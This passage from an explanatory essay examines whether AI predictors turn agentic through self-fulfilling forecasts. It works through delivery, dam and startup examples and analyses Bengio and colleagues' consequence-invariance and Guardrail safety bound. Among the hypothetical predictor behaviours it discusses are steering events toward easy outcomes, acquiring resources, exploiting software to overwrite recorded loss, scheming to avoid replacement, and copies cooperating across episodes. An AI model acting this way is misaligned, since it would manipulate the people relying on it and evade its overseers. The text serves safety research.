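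Maxwell later doubted this would always happen. Changing the announcement can make one part of a story more plausible and another part less so, so the revisions might stall. He still thought a self-consistent story would be among the most plausible available, so a good search would tend to find one.

Nested simulation could have a similar effect. A predictor might simulate itself, including its simulation of itself, until the innermost copy runs out of computing power and crashes. The copy above it forecasts a world in which the oracle is silent, and in the founder's case it gets 0.4. The next copy forecasts what happens when the oracle announces 0.4, and each layer above that gets closer to 0.1. Ordinary repeated use could do the same if each new forecast took the previous one into account. So could two predictors that had no information about themselves but received each other's forecasts.

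As a remedy, Maxwell suggested asking a predictor what will happen if people ignore its forecast and those of any other highly accurate predictor. People could then ask separately what would follow from a particular action. He also thought that better inference algorithms might help.

### How much of the reply survives

Christiano's description of training holds up. When the outcome reaches the training code as a fixed number, the influence term drops out, and neither Demski's nor Maxwell's arguments restore it. But the loops Maxwell described run while the predictor works out a forecast, so they can occur however the developers trained it. The reply therefore gives good reason to doubt that ordinary training teaches a predictor to seek influence, but much less reason to expect its forecasts to be harmless or to favour no particular outcome.

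The reply also applies only where developers train in the ordinary way. *AI Safety* (2026) contrasts the Predictor in the Scientist AI design with current frontier models, which it says are rewarded for the effects of their predictions after deployment. That description fits a system updated on its users' reactions better than it fits a forecaster trained on old questions. Oesterheld and colleagues add that the right incentives in training may not be enough, because a trained model could still pursue a different objective on new questions.

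Developers can avoid the drift towards fixed points by training only on outcomes that the forecast could not have changed. Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes one way to do this. The system answers every question, but for a random few it hides the answer from everyone until the outcome is known, and the developers train only on those. Since the system cannot predict which answers will be hidden, it should treat all the questions alike. Alex Turner objected in the comments that a capable system might tamper with the grading equipment, which is a physical device. Christiano replied, as he had to Dai, that gradient descent wouldn't select for tampering.

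However often the developers retrained it, such an oracle would keep learning that 40% of founders succeed and would keep announcing 0.4. Among founders who read the answer, about 31% would succeed, compared with 10% under ordinary retraining, but the forecast would always be about nine points too high. Heitzig similarly objects to questions about unread answers because the founder knows when she asks that she will read the reply, but the forecast describes a company whose investors never heard it.

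## The reply that a score for one forecast gives no reason to plan ahead or gather resources

Christiano doubted that training would produce a score-maximising predictor. According to another reply, even a predictor that did maximise its score would have no reason to plan ahead or gather resources, as long as that score covered only the forecast it was making.

### Two deliveries

Suppose a shop relies on a daily delivery, and on Monday the manager asks an oracle how likely that day's van is to arrive on time. Two answers would be self-fulfilling. If the oracle announces 0.9, the manager spends the morning helping to load the van, and it arrives on time with probability 0.9. If the oracle announces 0.8, the manager worries and spends the morning hiring a second driver. The loading goes a little worse without her, so the probability falls to 0.8, but the second driver starts work on Tuesday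 and raises the probability that Tuesday's van arrives on time from 0.5 to 0.95. The oracle forecasts Tuesday's delivery accurately in either case.

| Monday's forecast | Monday's Brier loss | Tuesday's chance | Tuesday's Brier loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.2075 |

A myopic predictor counts only Monday's loss, which is 0.09 if it announces 0.9 and 0.16 if it announces 0.8, so it announces 0.9. A predictor that adds up both days' losses gets 0.34 for announcing 0.9 and 0.2075 for announcing 0.8, so it announces 0.8. It accepts an extra loss of 0.07 on Monday to save 0.2025 on Tuesday. In effect, it has spent the shop's money on a second driver, although the manager only asked about a van. Both predictors maximise a score and make forecasts that come true, and they differ only in which days they count.

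There are predictors between these two. If w is the weight a predictor gives to Tuesday's loss, it announces 0.8 when

0.16 + 0.0475 · w < 0.09 + 0.25 · w

which means when w is greater than about 0.35. A predictor that counted Tuesday a third as much as Monday would still announce 0.9.

The myopic predictor has w = 0, so its sum leaves out any effect of Monday's forecast on Tuesday. The same reasoning applies to money, computing power, a good reputation and continued operation, which help a score-maximising predictor only by improving a score that it counts. If they arrive after the present forecast's score is final, they can't improve that score, so the predictor has no reason to accept even a tiny loss to get them.

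A score for one forecast also gives the predictor no reason to avoid planning ahead or gathering resources. If two forecasts tied in score on Monday and one would make the shop more dependent on the predictor, the predictor would be indifferent between them, and its selection rule would break the tie. A rule that always broke such ties the same way could still steer the shop over the years.

### What the argument needs

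*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) gives a formal version of the argument for BoMAI, an agent that learns from rewards. BoMAI is in a closed room, and its episode ends by the time the door opens. A plan to gain power in the outside world is useless to BoMAI because its rewards for the episode are already fixed by the time the plan could take effect. It may still seek power inside the room.

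The paper adds that BoMAI must also believe that outside events can't change its rewards. If it wrongly thought they could, it would have a reason to interfere with them. The paper argues that BoMAI's model of the world becomes accurate about the situations its own behaviour leads to, so it should eventually become unambitious. Early on, its model may still be wrong.

*Scheming AIs* (2023) describes how an AI with goals that reach beyond the episode might seek a high reward within it, because doing well in training could give that AI, or others with similar values, more power later. Such a predictor might announce 0.9 on Monday, just as a myopic one would, but do so to avoid being replaced. The two would look the same in the shop's records. The reply therefore applies if a predictor is myopic, but a good record of single forecasts doesn't establish that it is.

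Most forecasters also differ from BoMAI in when they are scored. BoMAI's rewards are final before anything it does can affect the outside world, whereas a forecaster is usually scored on events in the outside world, after people have heard its answer and acted on it.

### A distant date inside one episode

A forecast can be scored long after it is made. Suppose a town asks an oracle whether its old dam will still be standing in fifty years. A high forecast would persuade lenders to pay for yearly repairs, cutting the risk of failure to 0.1% a year. A middling forecast would leave the risk at 2% a year. After a very low forecast, people would move away and the town would stop maintaining the dam, raising the risk to 10% a year. Each forecast would come true. The table gives the expected loss for forecasts one year and fifty years ahead.

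| What the town does | Loss on the one-year question | Chance that the dam stands after fifty years | Loss on the fifty-year question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for repairs | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.046 |
| Carries on as before | 0.02 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Abandons the dam | 0.09 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

A score-maximising predictor choosing among these true forecasts gets the dam repaired if the question is about next year and abandoned if it is about fifty years ahead, though it is equally myopic in both cases. A small yearly risk adds up over fifty years, so even a well-kept dam might fail, whereas neglect makes failure almost certain.

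Hubinger and colleagues remark that predictable worlds are generally not good ones. That seemed doubtful for a single share price, but it is more convincing for long-term questions about things that can be destroyed only once. The figures in the dam example are invented, and a town that cared about its dam might pay for repairs whatever the oracle announced.

By the strict definition, the predictor still has no long-horizon objective, because the dam's fate is settled within its present episode. But that episode lasts fifty years, so the definition gives little reassurance. The predictor can also benefit from resources, since decades of other people's money and work can improve its score, and this gives it a reason to choose forecasts that direct them. It has no reason to keep itself running, though, because its expected loss would be the same if the town switched it off as soon as it had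 answered. It also makes no plan across episodes, since announcing the number is its only action.

Developers could restore BoMAI's protection by having an evaluator score the forecast before anyone else reads it. The score would then depend on how well the forecast agreed with the evaluator's judgment rather than on what happened to the dam, and the evaluator doesn't know what will happen in fifty years.

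### Objectives that add up many scores

The argument from myopia fails more plainly when a predictor is scored on more than one forecast. *Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical model that forecasts what a camera in an AI laboratory will show. Its objective adds up its errors on all future footage, with less weight on later footage. Bob, one of the staff who consult the model, suspects that his colleague Alice is plotting against him and asks it what she will do. If the model forecasts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her and she does denounce him. If it forecasts that she will support him, he tries to make peace and she supports him. *Predictors as Agents* argues that the model would announce whichever future was simpler to predict.

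The weights determine how much accuracy the model would give up at the first step to make its later forecasts more accurate. If the weight falls by a tenth at each step, the later steps together count nine times as much as the first, so the model would accept an extra error of 0.07 at the first step to reduce the error at each later step by 0.008. It would have a reason to prefer a permanent feud or a permanent peace to a friendship that might go either way, even if this made its forecasts for the first week worse.

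The essay's author later withdrew the argument. Suppose a model expects the feud with probability 70% and the peace with probability 30%, and makes forecasts in those proportions. The outcomes will then occur in the same proportions, so training does not push the model towards the outcome that is easier to predict. The author still expected simpler self-fulfilling forecasts to get more weight because of how models learn. The correction undermines the essay's account of how a model would come to choose the easier future, but a predictor that already maximised its total score would still choose it.

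A predictor might instead want to be accurate over its whole working life. All three reassuring claims then fail, because the predictor prefers some outcomes beyond its present forecast, can plan from one forecast to the next, and would benefit from extra computing power in nearly everything it did. Hudson and Treutlein described two objectives for such a predictor. Maximizing total accuracy would also give it a reason to avoid being switched off, while minimizing total error might not.

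Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a persistent goal of accuracy, like other persistent goals, would lead a capable system to protect itself and acquire resources. They answer it with consequence-invariant training, and with the Predictor's lack of memory as a further safeguard, but don't claim that an accuracy goal would be harmless. They also forbid developers from choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by comparing the errors each made after release.

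The delivery example shows why that last rule matters. Suppose developers train two predictors on single forecasts and put each in its own shop. On the first day of each pair, one happens to announce 0.9 and the other 0.8. After many pairs of days, the predictor that announced 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.10 a day, compared with 0.17 for the other. If the developers keep the one with the lower average, they select the predictor that invests, even though training never scored either predictor on more than one forecast at a time.

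Krueger and colleagues, whose work prompted Heitzig's worry about a preference for easier worlds, studied such incentives in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call a learner's incentive to change its own future data hidden if, even with unlimited training, the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance. Hiding the incentive can be useful because it keeps the learner from exploiting its influence. But they warn that a seemingly harmless change to the learning algorithm can reveal the incentive, and they built simple tests to find out which algorithms do this. Two developers could therefore score each forecast the same way and end up with different predictors because one added a step that compares whole models.

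### Answers longer than a number

A probability rounded to two decimal places gives an oracle 101 possible answers. If the oracle had only two acceptable choices for each word of a 300-word reply, the number of possible replies would have 91 digits. Most of them would have no unusual effect on the reader, but a score-maximising predictor would search for the few that came true most reliably. Armstrong's fourteen-digit profit forecast, with its hidden message, shows that a long enough number can also have an unusual effect on the reader.

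In the shop, the oracle could reply on Monday that the van will arrive on time because the manager will have phoned a particular haulage firm, and give the firm's number. If the firm can send a driver within the hour, the spare driver improves the score for Monday's forecast. The myopic predictor then has a reason to hire him, which it lacked when he could not start until Tuesday. A predictor that could announce only a probability might also lead the manager to look for a driver, but she would have to think of it herself and find one in time.

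*Predictors as Agents* describes a more extreme possibility, a speech that makes its hearers repeat it and then kill themselves or behave in some other very predictable way. The essay doesn't claim that such a speech exists. It argues more broadly that a complex environment probably has a very large set of self-fulfilling forecasts, and that choosing the best-scoring one can produce extreme results.

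Hubinger and colleagues also discuss a model that recognises a passage as its own work and tries to forecast how the passage will continue. Any continuation it writes is a correct forecast, so accuracy no longer restricts its choice. They think developers will have to solve this problem anyway, because a model that only forecasts its own words is useless.

Dai developed Turner's worry about tampering in a comment on *Partial Agency*, a 2019 essay by Demski. A model might output text that exploited a flaw in the software reading its answers, take over the computer and overwrite the recorded loss. This could happen within a single question, so myopia wouldn't prevent it. Another commenter thought it very unlikely, because trained models tend to pursue simple goals that they can specify from their input, and the contents of a particular memory cell are not such a goal. Dai replied that with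 varied enough data and enough training, a model that aimed for a low recorded loss would outperform one with a simpler goal. Demski thought the commenter was probably right about real models, but agreed that myopia doesn't guarantee that a predictor will only adjust its answers to fit the world.

Part of the disagreement depends on what "maximising a score" means. A predictor that wants the best result from the scoring formula, applied to its answer and the true outcome, gains nothing by overwriting the record, but one that wants the recorded number to be good could get it by tampering. For the second kind of predictor, control over the computer is a useful resource before the question closes. The claim that a myopic predictor has no use for resources therefore fails whenever the predictor can use its answer to obtain them in time to affect its score on that question. Such a predictor may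 still want nothing after the question closes and make no plan for the next one.

### Copies that expect to choose alike

So far, every predictor that counted only its present episode has been unable to plan beyond it. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes how this limit might fail. In one example, an agent can press a button that gives it +1 in its present episode and gives −10 to the agent in the next. An agent that cares only about its own episode seems bound to press the button, because pressing adds 1 whatever the previous agent did.

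But suppose the agent in each episode is a copy of the same system and knows it. It can then expect the previous agent to have reasoned as it does. If they all press the button, each agent after the first gets +1 and −10, a total of −9. If none of them presses it, each gets 0. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its predecessor's choice will therefore not press. This reasoning, called superrationality, makes agents that care only about the present behave in ways that look far-sighted.

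The copies don't need to match perfectly. Refraining is the better choice as soon as the agent thinks its predecessor is more than ten percentage points likelier to have refrained if the agent itself refrains. Suppose the shop faced Monday's choice every day, so that each announcement of 0.8 worsened that day's oracle's score by 0.07 and improved the next day's by 0.2025. Announcing 0.8 would then be the better choice once the corresponding difference in probability exceeded about 35 percentage points. This matches the weight of 0.35 on Tuesday's score that made announcing 0.8 on Monday worthwhile. Expecting copies to choose alike therefore has the same effect on the forecast as caring about the next day directly.

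The essay reaches a similar result for an agent that doesn't know which episode it is in. If pressing the button reduces the reward of every agent after the thousandth episode by 10, an agent that thinks it has more than a 10% chance of being one of them will refrain for selfish reasons. Hubinger and colleagues apply the idea to a predictor whose developers feed each output back in as the next input. Even if it cared only about the short run, such a predictor might choose an early forecast that makes later ones easier, because it might not know which forecast in the chain it was making or might be willing to cooperate with its other versions.

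In these cases, no copy has a long-horizon objective, but together they act as though they shared one. They can plan across episodes, and resources that only later copies will use are still useful to them. They don't need to communicate or remember one another, so the Scientist AI design's lack of memory would not by itself rule out this behavior.

However, this cooperation may be fragile. On the first day, the oracle has no predecessor whose sacrifice could benefit it, so it announces 0.9. On the second day, the oracle knows this, so it would learn nothing new about the first day's choice from its own sacrifice, and it announces 0.9 too. The same reasoning applies on every later day. Cooperation survives only if the copies are unsure of their place in the sequence, don't follow the reasoning back to the first day, or choose a policy as if they didn't yet know which day it was. A forecaster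 usually needs to know the date, but it may not know how many forecasts came before.

Xu and Hubinger suggest building agents with a deliberately limited "dumb decision theory". Such an agent would always defect against its copies and never doubt which episode it was in. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action brings about, has most of the properties they want. They warn that a causal agent would do worse than a superrational one in many of these situations and so might modify itself into one. The incentive to do so should be weaker for a strictly myopic agent, because much of the gain would come after its own episode.

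Training may also discourage this kind of cooperation. A commenter on their essay expected reinforcement learning to teach defection if it adjusted the agent after each reward and training included such situations. Selection among whole agents might favour cooperation instead, as it favoured the predictor that announced 0.8 in the two shops.

Demski makes a related argument about supervised learning, in which a model learns from questions paired with their answers. Suppose part of a neural network gives a worse answer on Monday, and this makes Tuesday's question easier. Training weakens that part because of Monday's loss. On Tuesday, training strengthens whichever parts answer well, including those that did nothing on Monday to make the question easier. Parts that don't give worse answers on Monday should therefore take over in time. Reinforcement learning can credit a later reward to an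 earlier action, so it can favour giving the worse answer. Demski calls these very rough intuitions and notes an exception. If a single coherent optimiser inside the network produced both forecasts, training would strengthen it on Tuesday for doing well on the easier question it had created on Monday.

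## The reply that harmful steering needs coordination nothing selects for

Demski's exception was that a network might contain one coherent optimiser, which ordinary training would strengthen. Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the Montréal nonprofit LawZero, give the most developed answer to this concern. They argue that a predictor can cause the harms they fear most only by making many errors that fit together, that very few possible predictors make such errors, and that nothing in their training method would favour those few. From this they derive a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

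### What the Predictor estimates

The Predictor learns to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after updating some initial beliefs on a body of data. In symbols,

P_n(·) = P_0(· | D_n)

where P_0 is the prior (the initial beliefs) and D_n is a dataset of n records. The prior covers causal models of the world, written as programs, and favours shorter ones. The training loss, J, is zero only for a Predictor that agrees with the posterior on every question.

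Most of the records describe someone saying something. If a newspaper claims that a bank will fail, the dataset records that the newspaper made the claim on a certain date, which is true whatever happens to the bank. The Predictor has to estimate separately whether the claim is true. Bengio and colleagues hope this will teach it to explain people's goals and deceptions, whereas a model trained to continue human text might learn to imitate them.

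The dataset stays fixed during a training run, so the outcomes of released forecasts can't affect that run, but developers may add them to a larger dataset for a later one. Suppose the later dataset records that 308 of a thousand founders succeeded after hearing a forecast of 0.4. From this, the Predictor can learn the value of the reaction function at 0.4. If it wrongly treated the figure as the general success rate of startups, the drift from 0.4 down to 0.1 could begin again.

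To separate what a forecast causes from what it reveals, Bengio and colleagues treat a released forecast as an intervention. In causal modelling, an intervention, written do(·), sets a quantity from outside. A depositor who hears an expert predict a run on a bank learns something about the bank, because the expert probably has reasons. If someone had set the expert's forecast by rolling dice, it would reveal nothing about the bank's past, though it could still cause a run. So when the Predictor considers releasing a forecast, it may change its estimates of future events but not of past ones.

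The developers can then ask for the probability that the startup succeeds given a particular announcement. If the Scaffold announces 0.4, the probability is 0.31. If it announces 0.8, the probability is 0.8. Each question has one answer because the reaction function has one value for each announcement, so the posterior is well defined without any fixed point. The three fixed points matter only when the Scaffold must choose which number to release.

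The posterior also gives a probability if the question doesn't mention an announcement, but it depends on the prior over what the Scaffold will announce. If every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely under the prior, the founder's chance is the average of g over that range, about 0.46. This is a correct belief for someone who doesn't know what the Scaffold will announce, but it would be a bad public forecast, since announcing 0.46 would lower her chance to about 0.37.

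Learning the reaction function may be hard. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview of the design, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call answering such what-if questions accurately an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging small performative forecasts and adding the results to the dataset. The online essay *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system can't find the right causal model from data without making causal assumptions or taking actions of its own. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, for example that causes generally precede their effects and that people usually use causal language correctly. Such assumptions may be enough to predict how apples fall, but the data would contain few precedents for investors' reactions to a new kind of oracle. If the Predictor misjudged those reactions, the Scaffold could release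 a forecast that it wrongly expected to come true.

The Predictor has no memory, so it can't carry out plans that require it to store something for later. But the Scaffold may include a history of earlier questions when it queries the Predictor about the risk of harm, so the Predictor can still have information about the past.

### Shuffling the future

Fornasiere and colleagues describe a goal-directed agent as one that breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. Bengio and colleagues formalize this idea in their definition of consequence-invariance.

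Imagine a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. For every possible world in which it lands heads, there is a matching world with the same past in which it lands tails. A *shuffle*, written σ, reassigns possible worlds in this way. It must leave the past alone, and it must preserve the prior, meaning that every event has the same prior probability as its shuffled counterpart. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such shuffle, it gives the same answer to a question and to the shuffled version of that question:

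Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

Here Q(y | x) is the Predictor's probability for y given x. In the coin's case, heads and tails must get the same probability.

Few swaps qualify as shuffles. Swapping the founder's success with her failure doesn't, because the two have different prior probabilities and different effects on her staff and competitors. Bengio and colleagues say a shuffle must be a deep symmetry that preserves the logic of the whole world. Their model still guarantees many shuffles, because it represents chance as a supply of fair coin flips and allows any relabelling of future flips. They give relabellings of fixed points with equal prior probability as another example.

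The posterior has this property. The dataset belongs to the past, so a shuffle doesn't change it, and a shuffle preserves prior probabilities. Therefore

P_n(σy | σx) = P_0(σx and σy and D_n) / P_0(σx and D_n)

= P_0(x and y and D_n) / P_0(x and D_n)

= P_n(y | x)

A Predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also invariant, so invariance doesn't imply accuracy. A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly not be invariant, because its errors won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore impose the invariance requirement on training. The loss must be the same for a Predictor and its shuffled version, and an update from one Predictor to another must be as likely as the update between their shuffled versions.

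A training signal that prefers some outcomes breaks this rule. Suppose two Predictors, Q₁ and Q₂, are equally accurate, but once deployed, Q₁ makes event A more likely and Q₂ makes event B more likely, where A and B have the same prior probability. A developer who wants A to happen gives Q₁ the lower loss, so J(Q₁) < J(Q₂). A shuffle σ that swaps A and B reverses these effects. The shuffled Q₂ makes A more likely and the shuffled Q₁ makes B more likely, so the developer prefers the shuffled Q₂, and J(σQ₂) < J(σQ₁). If J were invariant under the shuffle, this would imply J(Q₂) < J(Q₁), which contradicts the developer's original preference.

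Bengio and colleagues present this as an informal argument covering a standard kind of violation. They leave open how the formal definition relates to their ban on training signals that reward a forecast's effects. They suggest a design that trains beliefs about the past on the dataset and then derives beliefs about the future from them, with a stop-gradient so that errors about the future can't alter beliefs about the past. They haven't yet worked out whether this design is enough to meet the formal definition, and they accept that invariance is hard to certify from a Predictor's behavior.

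### A random starting point

One of their examples shows what invariance can prevent. A counter moves one place at a time around a ring, such as the twelve hours on a clock face, and the forecast influences its direction. If the Predictor announces any probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the next step will be clockwise, that becomes the true probability.

A Predictor that favoured 12 o'clock could exploit this by announcing 0.75 when the hand was at 7 to 11, 0.25 when it was at 1 to 5, and 0.5 at 6 and 12. Every forecast would be accurate, and in the long run the hand would spend about a third of its time at 12, compared with a twelfth if the Predictor always announced 0.5.

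Suppose that after deployment a random draw decides where the hand starts. A shuffle that changes only this draw can move the hand's whole history round by one place. An invariant Predictor must give the same forecast before and after the shuffle, and so at every position. It therefore can't bring the hand to 12, because that would require pushing the hand clockwise at 9 and anticlockwise at 3. The hand remains equally likely to be anywhere.

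The Predictor could still announce 0.75 at every position, and the hand would keep going round clockwise. The shuffle protects the hand's final position from steering, but not its direction. Some steering also survives in a related example, a walk along a line. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many equally likely counterparts an outcome has, and that they haven't analysed this. Startups are a hard case by this standard, because failure and success are as different as a closed office and a full one.

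Invariance also depends on the prior. Suppose the prior is certain that the Scaffold will announce 0.1 to the founder. The posterior is then certain of it too and gives her a 10% chance of success, which is accurate. No shuffle can exchange 0.1 and 0.9, because their prior probabilities differ. The Predictor is honest and consequence-invariant, yet nine in ten founders fail. Bengio and colleagues concede in a footnote that a prior concentrated on a single fixed point passes their test, and that any definition the posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

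A milder bias would also satisfy the definition. If the prior assigned somewhat more probability to 0.1 than to 0.9, the two would no longer be counterparts, so the definition would not require the Predictor to treat them alike. Consequence-invariant training prevents developers from adding a preference through rewards, but it doesn't remove one already in the prior. Bengio and colleagues ask for a broad and neutral prior and exclude priors engineered to cause harm.

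### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety theorem begins with a harmful event, H, that people must specify, such as an AI system escaping human oversight or one actor gaining control of a large share of resources. Before the Scaffold releases a forecast, it uses the Predictor as a *Guardrail* to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of H compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so a rise from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70. If the estimated increase reaches a threshold α, the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

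A Predictor counts as dangerous if, even with its own Guardrail in place, it would raise the log-odds of H over a whole deployment by more than a limit called A_safe. The probabilities in this test come from the honest posterior, so a real hazard doesn't count if the data don't reveal it.

Training involves chance, because the network starts from random weights and sees the data in a random order. The same procedure could produce many different Predictors, and the theorem limits the probability that it produces a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues sort the possible Predictors into *loss bands*, each holding those with nearly the same training loss, and define two quantities:

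- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band when the weights are still random.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times training can multiply that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad · R_shell

The invented figures below show how the proof works. Each band starts with a few dangerous Predictors per million, and training increases their share.

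| Loss band | Dangerous per million at the start | Dangerous per million after training | Share of trained Predictors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| Middle | 4 | 8 | 15% |
| Low | 2 | 20 | 80% |

R_shell is 4 per million, from the middle band. C_bad must be at least 10, because the low band's fraction grew tenfold. With C_bad at 10, at most 40 per million of the Predictors in any band are dangerous after training. The overall probability is an average over the bands, weighted by how many trained Predictors each contains, so it can't exceed 40 per million, even though training moves most Predictors into the low band. Here it is about 17 per million.

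The proof needs no more than this, and all the difficulty lies in showing that R_shell is small and that C_bad is not large enough to cancel it. For readers who doubt the claim about C_bad, Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result that doesn't use it. With enough computation the Predictor approaches the posterior, so it ends up safe if the posterior is safe. The theorem is meant to cover Predictors that are not yet close to the posterior.

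### Ten thousand matching errors

In a talk, Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argued that agentic predictors occupy an exponentially small part of the space of possible predictors. The 2026 paper illustrates the idea with a Guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Suppose that harming 100 healthy users would require 100 manipulative messages to each, and that the Guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages as safe. If 1% of the Predictors in a band would misjudge any given message, and the errors were independent, the fraction that misjudged them all would be

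0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000

Bengio and colleagues say that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. R_shell is whatever the true fraction is.

The caveat matters because a neural network uses the same machinery to answer many similar questions. Suppose one Predictor in a million has a blind spot for gradual manipulation and misjudges each such message with probability 0.9999. It then misjudges all 10,000 messages with probability 0.37, so the dangerous fraction is at least about 4 in 10 million, which is still small but no longer astronomically small. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding aligned with the harm would be dangerous, but argue that it would be rare and would conflict with other things the Predictor has to get right, such as giving consistent answers to paraphrases.

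Their appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric one. It represents a Predictor's disagreement with the posterior as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. In the simplest case, all the arrows in a band have the same length and point in random directions. If there are a million dimensions and 100 of them matter to the harm, those 100 contain on average 0.01% of the arrow's squared length. Under the appendix's formula, the chance that they contain 1% or more is below 10^−7,800, and the chance that they contain 0.02% or more is at most about four in a billion. If the harm required only an average share, the formula would not show that it was unlikely.

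In this model, a given set of harmful errors makes up a larger share of the total disagreement when the total is small, so danger should become rarer as the Predictor becomes more accurate. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise claims that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. But the arrows might not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the protection can collapse if the harmful errors lie along directions that barely affect the loss, so they require training to give safety questions at least a minimum weight.

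A Predictor that has learned nothing poses a different problem. The Guardrail compares the estimated harm of releasing a message with that of staying silent. If the Predictor gives the same estimate for both, the difference is zero, and any positive threshold lets the message through. In the chatbot example, such a Predictor would misjudge all 10,000 manipulative messages for the same reason. Bengio and colleagues suggest that starting the network with probabilities near one half makes dangerous errors rarer, because the errors they have in mind require a very low estimate of harm. This is right for a rule that limits the level of risk, but it doesn't help with their own rule, which limits the increase in risk.

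Nobody would knowingly deploy an untrained Guardrail, and an ignorant Predictor that released only its own forecasts might do little damage. But R_shell is the largest fraction in any band, so one band full of ignorant Predictors could make it large. The refined bound in the appendix treats each band separately, and a bad band counts only while training still leaves Predictors in it.

### What training might favour

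Even if dangerous Predictors were extremely rare at first, training could make them common. If their starting fraction were 10^−20,000, training would have to multiply it by 10^19,994 to reach one in a million. An increase that large can't be ruled out, because trained networks have many abilities that a random network would almost never have. The loss bands account for part of this change, because the theorem compares a trained Predictor only with random ones that have the same loss. But they don't show that networks trained to a low loss resemble random networks that happen to have the same loss.

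The essay *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits past data is likely to be a consequentialist, one that chooses its outputs for their results, because such a model is more general than a collection of rules of thumb. If this is right, training on a fixed dataset could favour goal-directed models even though no signal rewards the effects of their outputs, and C_bad could be large.

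Bengio and colleagues reply that a Predictor with general reasoning ability would be dangerous only if it also made a coordinated set of errors. They argue that the loss penalises these errors and that nothing in the training signal favours that particular set. They add that an optimiser would be hard to hide. Another trained component, the Explainer, proposes plain-language statements that might account for an answer, and the Predictor has to assign probabilities to them. An optimiser would then either show up in these explanations or have to keep its errors consistent with them. They accept that a network could hold beliefs it can't put into words.

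The errors raise the average loss more when the relevant questions appear more often in training. If 10,000 of them were scattered among billions, getting them all wrong would hardly change it. The minimum weight on safety questions helps only if the developers know which questions those are.

The refined bound makes the disagreement easier to locate. For a single band, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous is at most

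exp(K + K₀ + ln N − d · Ψ)

K measures how far training can concentrate on dangerous Predictors by following features visible to it, such as the size of the gradients. K₀ measures how far the real random starting weights depart from an even spread, and N is the number of distinct error patterns that could cause the harm. The last term is the rarity that comes from having a very large number of directions, d. Bengio and colleagues expect K and ln N to grow only with the number of errors the harm requires, which should be far smaller than d. But they assume Ψ, the rarity per direction, is greater than zero. The argument that consequentialist models are favoured would be an objection to their expectation about K, and the shared blind spot would be an objection to their assumption about Ψ.

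### Harm without errors

The sparsity argument covers harms that need many coordinated errors or very large ones, but not a single accidental error, such as a false alarm that starts a bank run. Bengio and colleagues exclude such accidents, along with deliberate misuse and deployments in which several Predictors interact. The last exclusion matters because Hudson and Treutlein's two oracles arrived at a self-fulfilling forecast by responding to each other.

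Accurate self-fulfilling forecasts can also do harm. Let H be the event that fewer than 200 of a thousand founders succeed. If the Scaffold stays silent, about 400 succeed and H is almost impossible. If it announces 0.1 to all of them, about 100 succeed and H is almost certain, though every forecast is accurate.

The Guardrail might not catch this, since it examines one release at a time. Suppose the Scaffold keeps every probability at least one in a million away from 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues use a limit like this to keep the log-odds finite. Then no single announcement raises the log-odds of H by more than about 0.13. A Guardrail with a threshold of 0.2 would pass all thousand announcements, although together they raise the log-odds by more than 27.

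Bengio and colleagues recognise that releases which are acceptable one by one could add up to a large effect, so they also assume that the honest posterior, deployed behind its own Guardrail, stays within A_safe. In this example it doesn't, so the posterior is dangerous by their definition, and so are the Predictors closest to it. R_shell would then be close to 1, making the bound almost vacuous.

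They suggest dividing the allowed risk among the releases. With a total allowance of 1, each of the thousand founders would get 0.001. If the Scaffold always assumed that later founders would hear nothing, it would start withholding forecasts after about 470 founders had heard a forecast of 0.1. By then, about 140 startups that would have succeeded without a forecast would be on course to fail. Event H would not have happened, so those failures would not count as harm in the formal account.

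### The state of the evidence

Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and they say that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice. They propose training many networks from different random starts, then having people or programs search narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it, because almost any search would miss dangerous Predictors if they made up only one in a billion. They also suggest testing whether gradients and similar features can be used to tell dangerous Predictors from others with the same loss. If so, that would be a sign that K is large.

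LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. Bengio was more confident in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026, before the paper came out. He said he had found mathematical conditions under which the probability that the AI would do something bad of its own accord is vanishingly small. Wiblin notes in his summary that critics doubt the approach would be so technically solid in practice.

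Published criticism is mostly about the wider plan, and none seems to address the theorem itself. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects, for instance, that a system asked how to cure cancer might answer with steps that include building an agent to do it. The Predictor could give that answer honestly without having any goal of its own. Whether anyone received the answer would depend on the Guardrail and on the harms people had told it to look for.

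## How a consistent rule of choice can steer events without a goal

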